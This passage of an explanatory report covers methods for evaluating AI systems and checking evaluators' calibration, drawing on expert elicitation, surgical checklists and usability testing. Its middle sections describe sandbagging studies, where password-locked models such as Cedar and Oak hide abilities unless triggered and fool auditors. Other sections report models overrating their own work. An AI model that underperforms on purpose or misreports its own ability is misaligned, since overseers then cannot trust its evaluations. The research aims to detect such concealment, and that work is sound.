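A low alpha can also be a sign of real disagreement. Alpha was 0.22 for whether an agent reports its failures and 0.37 for whether it keeps untrusted text apart from instructions, and on both items the judges disagreed about who fell short. On a measure of how far two judges pick out the same shortfalls, where 1 is perfect, these items scored 0.25 and 0.42. The items on approval for real-world actions and on isolating code that the agent runs scored 0.82 and 0.88. So before dropping an item with a low alpha, A should look at the counts and check whether the decision that depends on the item ever changed.

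AgentStripes is a first application, not a controlled comparison. Naik and colleagues revised their software three times after seeing results on these 30 projects, and then revised the rules. All the judges were models from one family, there were no human raters, and no evidence yet links more stripes to fewer failures. They acknowledge these limitations and propose a validation study.

### Blank answers

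Respondents also leave questions unanswered, or never return the form. Suppose the company asks 20 sellers of invoice assistants whether their product handles credit notes. Twelve reply, and nine of them (75%) say it does. Even if every reply is accurate, the true share among all 20 could be anything from 45% (9 of 20) to 85% (17 of 20). If sellers whose products can't handle credit notes tend not to reply, the true share lies towards the bottom of that range.

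AgentStripes offers some indirect evidence that gaps are not random. Projects on which the judges could rate more items scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.69). The correlation was still 0.50 when Naik and colleagues considered only 15 items that were rated for nearly every project. Better-built projects may be better documented, or the selection of files may have favoured some projects, and the data can't separate these explanations. The gaps come from files that the judges did not see, so they aren't direct evidence about developers who decline to answer.

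A seller that expects to lose the contract by ticking "not tested" will tick "can" instead. The buyer should say in advance that "not tested" leads to a test, not a rejection, and that "can" without evidence will count as "not tested". The next version of AgentStripes will similarly split its own blank entries into material that the judges were not shown and material that the release doesn't contain.

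### Asking the system about itself

Unlike human respondents, the system can answer a thousand questions overnight. Several studies have compared models' predictions of their own performance with their actual performance.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model was overconfident. But most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't, so their answers gave some indication of which tasks were hard. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling the two apart, though successive Claude models did improve.

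Experience did not reliably correct the models' overconfidence. In a second experiment, each model could accept or decline nine paid tasks in a row, and it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half, but all the models still predicted success more than half the time. In a third experiment, ten models worked on longer software problems and gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the leading models.

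In *AgentTime*, a preliminary study of more recent models by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), agents rebuilt a program from its compiled version and then scored their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their scores were only weakly related to how well each run had gone. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to several runs that passed fewer than half the tests.

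Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. This is weak evidence of modesty, because Opus 5 passed about 97% of the tests and so had almost no room to overrate itself. On one program where both Opus 5 and Sol failed badly, both guessed about 70 when the real scores were 7 and 14.5. The models may simply give themselves much the same fairly high score however well they do, which would explain both results.

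The same study found such a habit in the agents' forecasts of their own working time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. GPT-5.5 finished in 17.5 minutes on average. Opus 4.8's average forecast of 99 minutes was close to its actual average of 85, but only because its runs happened to last about that long. An evaluator who checked only those averages would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.8 could predict its own working time. The forecasts also depended on wording, moving by 7% to 11% when "finish" replaced "complete" in the question.

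The choice of question may matter more. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to assess themselves in six ways besides confidence, on 38 tasks. In most settings, the models' ratings of the effort a task needs, and of their own ability at it, predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Effort ratings worked best on tasks that need reasoning and were also less optimistic. A might learn more by asking the assistant how much work an invoice takes than by asking how sure it is.

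None of this makes the system a reliable guide to its own limits. Even if it is well calibrated on single questions, that may not help A, who wants to know which kinds of task it does badly. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), one small model was better calibrated than another on individual answers, yet worse at ranking tasks by how well it did on them. The same paper estimated accuracy from a small set of questions with known answers, and for every model the estimate improved as the set grew. If A already has invoices with confirmed dates, the results of testing the system on a few of them will often be easier to trust than its own account of how well it does.

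### From answers to tests

An answer can change which tests A runs and in what order, and the useful response depends on what kind of answer it is.

| Answer | What A does next |
|---|---|
| "Can", with evidence | Runs a few cases under the office's own conditions |
| "Can", without evidence | Treats it as "not tested" |
| "Cannot" | Runs a few cases to find where the limit begins; tries better prompts if the aim is an upper bound |
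| "Not tested" | Tests it early, starting where a mistake would cost most |
| "Not known" | Asks the person named, then tests |
| Two respondents disagree | Tests it first, under both sets of conditions |

A few cases can refute a claim much more easily than confirm it. Suppose the developer reports 95% accuracy on scans and A tries five. If the claim is true, A will see two or more failures only about 2% of the time, so two failures are a good reason to test scans properly. But if the real figure is 80%, all five will succeed about a third of the time. Five successes justify moving on to a neglected area for now, but A's report should not repeat the 95% as a finding.

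For the same reason, a questionnaire answer alone should not fill a cell of the test grid. The safety items in AgentStripes follow this rule, since documentation alone cannot take an agent past two stripes. Evaluators can put the respondent's answer in the cell, in a different colour from the test results, and replace it when the test is done. If time runs out first, readers can still see which parts of the report come from testing and which come only from respondents' answers.

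## How is an evaluator's confidence checked?

A reported that the invoice assistant scored 79% on 29 invoices and that no simple change would raise the score by many points. The company doesn't know how far to trust the second claim, because A gave no probability for it and didn't define "many points". Suppose the company asks A to give a probability for every such claim and to word each one so that someone else can check it later.

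| Kind of claim | A's wording | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a task | "90% sure that the assistant gets the payment date right on at least nine clean PDFs in ten" | A larger test on clean PDFs |
| The score lies in an interval | "80% sure that its accuracy on next year's invoices will be between 65% and 90%" | Next year's accuracy |
| No easy improvement remains | "85% sure that another evaluator could not add five points in two days" | Another evaluator with two days |

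Claims that the assistant cannot do something are harder to settle, since an untried prompt might have worked. An evaluator who mostly makes such claims will look well calibrated as long as nobody tries hard to refute them.

### Comparing claims with results

Over several evaluations, A makes 20 claims at 90% confidence, and 15 of them prove right. A calibrated evaluator would expect 18 but could be unlucky. The chance of getting 15 or fewer right is

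P(X ≤ 15) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 15, which is about 0.043

A calibrated evaluator would do this badly or worse about 4% of the time, so the company has fair grounds for suspecting that A is overconfident and should probably discount A's next "90%".

The check often misses overconfidence, though. If A's claims are right only three times in four, A still has about a 41% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. The calculation also assumes the claims are independent. If five of them depend on the same scanning software, one fault in it can make all five wrong, so 20 claims about ten systems are a better test than 20 claims about one.

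The Brier score handles claims made at different levels of confidence. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim proves right and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A score of zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A was 90% confident in each of 20 claims, and 15 were true, so A's score is (15 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.21. If A had said 75% each time, the score would have been 0.1875, so overconfidence added only 0.0225. The remaining 0.1875 comes from giving every claim the same probability.

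B also makes 20 claims, and 15 are right. But B was 90% confident in 15 of the 20, and 14 of those were right. B was 20% confident in the other five, and one was right. B's Brier score is 0.0875, less than half of A's, because B could tell which claims to doubt.

The usual measure for intervals is coverage, the share that contain the true value. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, give the example of an expert whose 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated if eight out of ten contain the truth. They score informativeness, the narrowness of the intervals, separately. An evaluator who always wrote "between 0% and 100%" would have full coverage but give no information about the true value.

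A's interval for the final run, 62% to 90%, accounts only for chance in which 29 invoices A drew. It doesn't account for new suppliers, changes by the provider or staff who word their questions differently. If A offers it as a forecast for next year, the true figure will probably fall outside it more than 5% of the time. Comparing A's past intervals with later results would show how much wider A's forecasts should be.

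### Trying to beat the result

METR's guidelines suggest two ways to check afterwards whether an evaluator was right to claim that no easy improvement remained. Another team can try to improve the system's performance significantly, or the evaluators can compare their projections with what the system later achieves.

In the first test, the company gives B two days with the assistant, A's tuning invoices and the same permissions. B then runs the improved version on the 29 evaluation invoices. It passes four that A's version failed and fails one that A's version passed, for a total of 26 (90%) against A's 23 (79%). This 10-point gain could easily be chance, because only five results changed. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time. Testing a five-point claim takes hundreds of fresh invoices.

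If B finds no improvement, either none remains or B thinks too much like A to see it. Someone with a different background who hasn't read A's notes is more likely to find what A missed, but will spend part of the two days repeating A's work.

OpenAI rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold and nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. This resembled such a test, though nobody had planned it as one. ARC Prize had never claimed that its scaffold drew out the most a model could do, so no attestation failed, but any evaluator who had made that claim would have been badly wrong. Nobody seems to have published a set of attestations with probabilities and a count of how many held up, so professional evaluators' calibration on this question is unknown.

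The second test is to wait a year and run the same model with the best tools then available. The result bears on two claims that METR asks for, that the evaluators knew of no easy improvement and that their safety margin was large enough. If the model does better because of a technique that nobody had thought of at the time of the evaluation, the first claim was still true, but the margin may have been too small. If the technique had already been published, both claims are doubtful.

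During the wait, the provider may withdraw the model or change it under the same name. An agent whose new tools include web search may also find newly posted solutions to the test tasks.

### Planting an ability and looking for it

Neither of those tests shows the most the system can do. A password-locked model lets researchers know that limit because they build the hidden ability themselves.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model's answers whenever a password was missing. Evaluators try to reach the full performance without the password. If a model scores 40% without the password and 80% with it, and the evaluators reach 70%, they have recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%. Repeating this with several models gives a track record to compare with the evaluators' stated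 confidence.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked small models on tasks such as writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions, and tried several ways of training them further:

- A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred.
- Demonstrations from a weak model helped less. The locked models did better than the model they were copying, but often stayed far below their own ceiling, however many demonstrations they received.
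- With no demonstrations, reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that prove correct) often recovered most of the ability. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model's answers started out so bad that there was little to reward.

Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

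These researchers knew which models they had locked. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the exercise harder by hiding that from the evaluators. "Sandbagging" means that a model conceals its true ability during a test. At AISI, working with FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were harmless, but two of these had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had to say how likely each model was to be sandbagging. It spent up to 160 person-hours using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, then up to 80 more in which it could also train the models. These were its probabilities:

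| Model | Truth | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |
| *Brier score* | | *0.63* | *0.45* |

Before training was allowed, the team was more suspicious of every harmless model than of Cedar, and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. Even at the end, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The rules probably made the team look more overconfident than it was. To win, it had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each harmless one at most 50%, and Taylor and colleagues think this pushed its estimates up. The Brier scores are also rough because there were only five models.

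The second table shows how well each elicitation method worked. Some of these results come from analysis after the game, when the teams knew the answers.

| Method | Cedar, which sandbagged on many tasks | Oak, which sandbagged on hacking puzzles only | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Gained less than some harmless models | Gained 8 points | Often gained as much |
| Training on one correct demonstration of the same task | Exceeded its score with the password | Gained about 35 points | Some gained 10 points or more |
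| Training on a demonstration of a different task | Usually large gains | Not effective | The reference model also gained |
| Training against refusals | No gain | No gain | Not a useful comparison |

One demonstration of the right task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But it also taught harmless models something, so it didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. Even Oak's gain overstated how much ability it had hidden, since the trigger raised its score by only 13 points. This may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, but it is a serious problem for one who wants to accuse a model of hiding an ability.

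The team also ran out of time to try this training on the hacking puzzles, where the training would probably have caught Oak, or on Yew. Its 95% confidence about Yew therefore rested on the kind of evidence that had already misled it about Baobab and Maple.

Planted abilities are a limited test of evaluators. The locked models follow a simple rule that their makers trained into them, and an ability hidden for some other reason may be harder to bring out. Sandbagging could also be easier to detect in other models, since a model that reasons openly about underperforming might leave signs in its transcripts that Cedar, trained directly to copy a weaker model, did not. Both sandbagging models came from one base model, and the researchers say that the study's ten models and single team of evaluators can't support a detection rate. If evaluators recovered nine of ten planted abilities, the 95%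 interval for their chance of recovering the next one would still be about 60% to 98%, and only if that ability is hidden in the same way.

Researchers can also plant only abilities they already know how to bring out. A perfect record would therefore show that evaluators can reach known levels of performance, but not whether a system can exceed them.

### How large should a safety margin be?

The safety margin in METR's attestation allows for capability gains that someone may achieve after the evaluation, for example with better tools. The claim that this margin is large enough is a forecast, and evaluators can check it as they would any other forecast.

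Suppose a developer will restrict any model that can solve at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the evaluators measure 30%. For five earlier models, the best result in the year after the first evaluation was 6, 9, 11, 14 and 24 points higher than the first result. Adding a margin of 15 points, which would have been enough for four of the five, brings the new model to 45%, and it passes. It fails with a margin of 24 points, which would have been enough for all five, because its score becomes 54%.

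If the new model's gain resembles the earlier ones, it still has a one-in-six chance of being the largest of the six and exceeding even the larger margin. Reducing that chance to 5% by the same method would take records of 19 earlier models. Both figures assume that past gains are a guide to future ones, which may not be true if someone invents a new kind of scaffold or training.

The margin depends on how long it must last. A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can test it again every few months, so each margin has to cover only the time until the next test, as long as the provider can still restrict a model that fails. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, nobody can take them back. The margin then has to cover any gains that anyone may later achieve, and a short record of past gains is a poor basis for estimating those.

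### When does elicitation set an upper bound?

An evaluator who reports an upper bound claims that performance in use will not exceed it. Greenblatt and colleagues explain why this is hard to prove. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the ability itself, such as a French dictionary in a translation test. One successful prompt is therefore enough to prove that a model has an ability, but however many prompts fail, an untried one might still work.

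The claim is easier to defend when the worry is what people might get out of the system. When B tests whether a dishonest employee could extract suppliers' bank details, B stands in for that employee. If B has more time, skill and access than any employee, and the system stays the same, then B's best result is a reasonable bound on theirs. This argument compares the two sides' labour and skill, both of which the company can check. It is much weaker if the system keeps changing or if B stands in for anyone on the internet.

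A harder case is a model that underperforms in the test but may not do so in use. Prompting can't settle this, as Cedar demonstrated. Training the model on the task might, if three things are true:

- If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
- The training penalises underperformance.
- Underperformance that the training penalises goes away.

The evidence is best for the last of these, since a single demonstration was often enough to elicit the planted abilities. The first is doubtful for a model like Oak, which underperformed only on hacking puzzles, because training on other tasks did not unlock that ability. An evaluator who trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others could miss an ability that the model withholds on just one of the test tasks.

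The second depends on demonstrations at least as good as what the model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result with weak demonstrations makes it harder to rely on evaluations like the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3 in 2024, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem will grow if models surpass the people who write the demonstrations, or do best with methods that no person would use. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can reward a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one.

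Natural-looking scores, with more failures on hard tasks than on easy ones, give evaluators some reassurance about an ordinary model. They are a much weaker reason to skip these checks if the model might have been trained to fool evaluators, because Cedar's scores and mistakes resembled those of the real, weaker model it copied.

An upper bound therefore seems defensible when the system is fixed, the demonstrations are good and the training tasks resemble the ones that matter. In other cases the evaluator can still give a probability, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee. The company can probably ignore deliberate underperformance by the invoice assistant and worry about B's dishonest employee instead.

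### Structured expert elicitation

For some questions about an AI system, no test will give an answer in time. For example, a score on hacking puzzles doesn't measure how likely a criminal group is to succeed with the model's help. Organisations then turn to expert elicitation, and must also consider how well calibrated the experts are.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the structured versions back to the Delphi method of the 1960s, in which experts answer in several rounds, see anonymous feedback and interact only in controlled ways. A modified Delphi called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has become the usual choice in the AI studies here. It works like this:

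1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the truth lies between the first two.
2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to find out whether they understood the question differently and what evidence each has.
3. Each expert privately answers again.
4. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically, for example by averaging them.

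*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that participants don't have to agree or change their answers. Answering privately keeps the loudest member from swaying the group, and the four-part question is used because earlier research found that it reduces overconfidence.

Hemming and colleagues tested the procedure on 76 people, randomly assigned to eight groups. The participants forecast 14 quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and coral bleaching, and monitoring programmes later supplied the answers. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers, and discussion improved both. The experiment is good evidence for averaging but weaker evidence against unaided judgement, because even the first individual answers used the four-part question, and no group simply discussed a quantity and wrote down a number.

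Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by their performance on test questions, rather than equally as in simple averaging. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. Before or alongside the real questions, each expert answers ten or more test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question the expert gives three values, normally the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall outside the outer two values on about one question in ten, and it would do so on five questions out of ten only about once in 600 such tests.

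The full method uses all the gaps between the three values to calculate a probability of this kind, called statistical accuracy. It multiplies this by a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a threshold. This heavily favours accuracy. An expert with an accuracy of 0.5 and an informativeness of 1 gets about 170 times the weight of one with an accuracy of 0.001 and an informativeness of 3.

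Aspinall and colleagues examined a World Health Organization study that asked experts which foods cause disease. Only four of the 72 experts reached the usual 5% threshold of statistical accuracy, compared with 29% in other studies that used the same elicitation method. Experts who gave the narrowest ranges tended to be the least accurate (a rank correlation of −0.40), so giving more weight to those who sounded surest would have reduced accuracy. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average, although confidence in a particular judgement may carry some information.

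Performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of the WHO study's 112 distinct panels, and in 97% of 33 panels from earlier studies. Both figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the same test questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* cites a stricter check by Eggstaff and colleagues, who used some of the test questions in 62 studies to set the weights and the rest to judge the result. According to Aspinall and colleagues, performance weights also beat equal weights on that kind of check. The WHO panels also shared many members, so their results are far from independent.

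The company could use Cooke's method on its own evaluators by asking each to forecast the assistant's accuracy on ten kinds of document that the company has already tested, without showing them the results. It would then know whose forecasts about untested documents to take seriously.

### What happened when experts judged AI

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour IDEA workshop on malware. The experts were told that an earlier study with professional forecasters had put a cybercrime group's chance of successfully building and deploying malware without an AI model at 25%. For each of five increasingly difficult puzzles from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that the International Network also used, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its model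 could reliably solve. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

Seven experts answered all the questions, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The other five split into two groups. One thought that a model that solves hard puzzles would help criminals a lot, because many of them lack technical skill. The other thought it would help less, because real malware development is messier than the puzzles.

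On the fourth puzzle, the first group's three published answers ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards. The second group's two answers were 32% and 35% before, and both were 33% afterwards. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Anyone who had run only one of the groups would have seen the experts converge and might have mistaken their agreement for accuracy. Five people are too few to show that discussion generally has this effect, but A and B, with the same list and the same blind spot, had the same problem.

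In a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 cybersecurity experts and gave the nine who took part a detailed model of a ransomware attack. They asked each expert for up to about 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every puzzle, however hard.

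No true values were available, so the researchers checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people who know they are outliers perhaps should. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. This measures consistency with the group, so a well-informed expert who rightly disagreed with everyone would score badly. The researchers also point out that all nine experts might be far from the truth.

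They also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer in the role of five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, it often gave lower estimates, by up to 70%. Its five "experts" also disagreed less than the people did. This may be real agreement, or the model may have made the same mistake in every role. *Scalable Delphi* mentions an earlier study in which a language model instead rated scenarios higher than people did.

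Neither AI study scored its experts on questions with known answers, as Cooke's method requires, and neither had a comparison group that made estimates without the protocol. The organisers of the next study could easily add ten test questions, such as what share of a benchmark a forthcoming model will solve, and check the experts' answers when the model comes out.

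## What does evidence from medicine, hiring and usability testing show?

Surgeons, usability testers and employers have studied structured methods for much longer than AI evaluators have. How far their results apply to AI depends on whether the thing assessed stays the same between assessments, whether assessors later learn how accurate they were, whether the checklist is short, and whether anybody checked that people followed it.

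### Eight hospitals and a list of 19 items

The best-known study of omissions, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items are basic, such as confirming who the patient is, checking that antibiotics were given within the past hour, and counting the sponges.

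Eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania, recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded outcomes for 3,955 more.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in hospital | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Patients with any major complication, including death | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Patients who received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked | 34.2% | 56.7% |

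The last row measures omissions directly. Surgical teams already knew that antibiotics prevent infection, but before the checklist they gave them correctly to only 56% of the patients who needed them. After the checklist was introduced, that rose to 83%.

Whether the extra steps caused the fall in deaths and complications is less clear. If they had, complications should have fallen most at the hospitals that improved most on the six steps, but they did not. The rank correlation between the two changes across the eight hospitals is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few hospitals. At one hospital, 94% of patients were already getting all six steps, and that share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Team introductions and briefings may have helped there, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held them.

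At another hospital, no patient received all six steps before or after, because staff almost never recorded an airway check. But correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. An all-or-nothing compliance score was zero both times, so it did not show the biggest improvement in the study.

The study had no control group, so each hospital served as its own comparison. People also tend to work better when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the operating room made no difference to the results, but every hospital knew it was taking part.

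### The same idea across a province

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with the three months after, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

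The study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller benefit, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.80 to 1.03. If the whole difference in deaths were real, there would have been about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

The two studies conflict less on deaths than their headline results suggest. In the four high-income hospitals of the WHO study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but this change, like the one in Ontario, was not statistically significant. Ontario also had fewer deaths to prevent, because about 61% of its operations were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the WHO study. The results on complications are harder to reconcile. Complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the four WHO hospitals but hardly changed in Ontario. This may be partly because trained staff followed patients in the WHO study, while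 the Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which can miss complications.

Six of the Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals, chance alone could produce about five significant changes. Urbach and colleagues point out that hospitals that improve are more likely to publish their results, so a literature of single-hospital studies will look too favourable. The same could happen in AI evaluation if teams write about a protocol only when it seemed to help.

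### Compliance in form only

Ontario's hospitals reported using the surgical safety checklist in at least 98% of operations from the summer of 2010 onwards. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) give reasons to doubt such figures in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. They interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario, and most said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently. Several said that staff marked it complete when it was not. One Ontario surgeon said that nurses are inclined to do this because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation went ahead.

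Many hospitals had also rewritten the list to fit their existing routines, sometimes removing the conversation between team members. The researchers had invited more than 900 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger feelings than the rest. The interviews show how false ticks come about, but not how common they are.

Other studies compared the record with what teams did. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found the checklist form in 93% of patients' charts, but only 22% of the forms had every item ticked. It cites an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of 99% of operations and at the end of 2%. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers into ten hospitals because hospitals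 in the state called the checklist standard practice, while a survey suggested that they used it inconsistently. The observers recorded 854 cases and found that compliance fell short.

Compliance can also fade. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* reports that staff filled in a checklist for 89% of logged operations in May 2012, soon after their training, and for 18% in November. Some forms lacked dates, so the monthly figures are uncertain, but the missing dates are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

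It is unclear whether poor compliance explains the Ontario result. The best evidence that it might is a study of one Dutch hospital, where staff completed the checklist in full for 39% of operations and deaths were lower only among those patients. Urbach and colleagues cite an odds ratio of 0.23 for them, while the gynaecological study cites 0.44 from the same research. Both figures probably overstate the checklist's benefit, since a team is more likely to finish it when the patient is stable and nobody is in a hurry.

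Other explanations are possible. The eight hospitals in the WHO study each had a local leader, a visit from the researchers and information about their weak spots. Ontario required no formal team training, though nearly all its hospitals offered some kind of instruction. According to Urbach and colleagues, the other studies with large effects had either trained whole teams or used a much longer set of checklists, and as of 2014 no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked.

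A fair test of a checklist has to measure compliance separately from the outcome, because otherwise any disappointing result can be blamed on people not really using the checklist. This is much easier in AI evaluation than in surgery. Suppose evaluator A ticks "Read every failed transcript" on the checklist for the invoice assistant, but the log shows that A opened only four of the 11. The company could prevent this by replacing the tick with a box for the cause of each failure, which A can't fill in sensibly without reading the transcript. It could also have evaluator B reread two randomly chosen transcripts.

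The surgical evidence supports procedural checklists for AI evaluation more strongly than it supports test grids. A procedural checklist, with steps such as freezing the set-up before the final run, resembles a surgical checklist because it reminds people to do a few things they already know about. A test grid is meant to lead evaluators to faults nobody has thought of, and the surgical studies provide little evidence on whether it does. The CheckList trial, in which testers with a list of capabilities found more bugs, is more relevant to test grids, though it was small.

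Even for procedural steps, surgery has two advantages over AI evaluation. Earlier research had found that giving antibiotics on time cuts wound infections by between a third and nearly nine tenths, while hardly any step in an AI evaluator's checklist has a measured benefit. Surgeons also learn within 30 days whether the patient recovered, whereas if A forgets to test credit notes, nobody may notice until a supplier complains.

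### Four people, the same recordings, different problems

In a usability test, an evaluator watches people try to use a product to see where they get stuck. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped sessions. Together they listed 93 different problems. Only 20% appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one.

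Those percentages allow a rough estimate of how many problems smaller groups would have found. About 19 problems were on all four lists, 43 were on one, and 31 were on two or three, which is why some rows give a range.

| Number of evaluators | Problems found, on average | Share of the 93 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 to 53 | 49% to 57% |
| 2 | 66 to 72 | 71% to 77% |
| 3 | 82 | 88% |
| 4 | 93 | 100% |

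The four evaluators together found 100% of the problems only by definition, because nobody knows how many all four missed. The fourth evaluator added about 11 new problems on average, so a fifth would probably have found more. Agreement was better on severe problems, but far from good, with 41% on all four lists and 22% on only one.

*The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies of three common methods, found the same pattern among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. One of the methods was heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators check an interface against a short list of design principles, so using such a list doesn't remove the effect. The usability research firm MeasuringU reports in *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* that agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65%, depending on the study and method.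 Some of that range comes from how researchers decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same problem, which people also disagree about.

Sauro, Atkins and colleagues explain in *Is What You See What You Get?* that evaluators' findings differ more when fewer things are held constant, such as the tasks, the users and the part of the interface under test. A protocol that fixes these things should therefore make findings more similar, but large differences can remain. The four evaluators in 1998 watched the same tapes, so all of these things were the same for them, and they still produced very different lists.

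Usability testing is probably the closest of the four fields to AI evaluation, because reading an AI system's transcripts is nearly the same job. It also points to a gap in the studies of rubrics. A and B agreed closely when they scored each other's transcripts, but they were answering a set question about payment dates. If they had instead read the transcripts and listed everything wrong with the assistant, their lists might have differed as much as the usability evaluators' did. The usability results also suggest that a single reader doing METR's transcript review would miss a good deal.

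The effect is likely to be at least as large with AI systems, because an AI system may answer A and B differently, whereas everyone who opens the same version of an ordinary program sees the same screens. Usability testers and AI evaluators can both fix a reported problem and see whether users still stumble over it, but they get no feedback on problems that nobody reported.

### Structured interviews and the shrinking estimates

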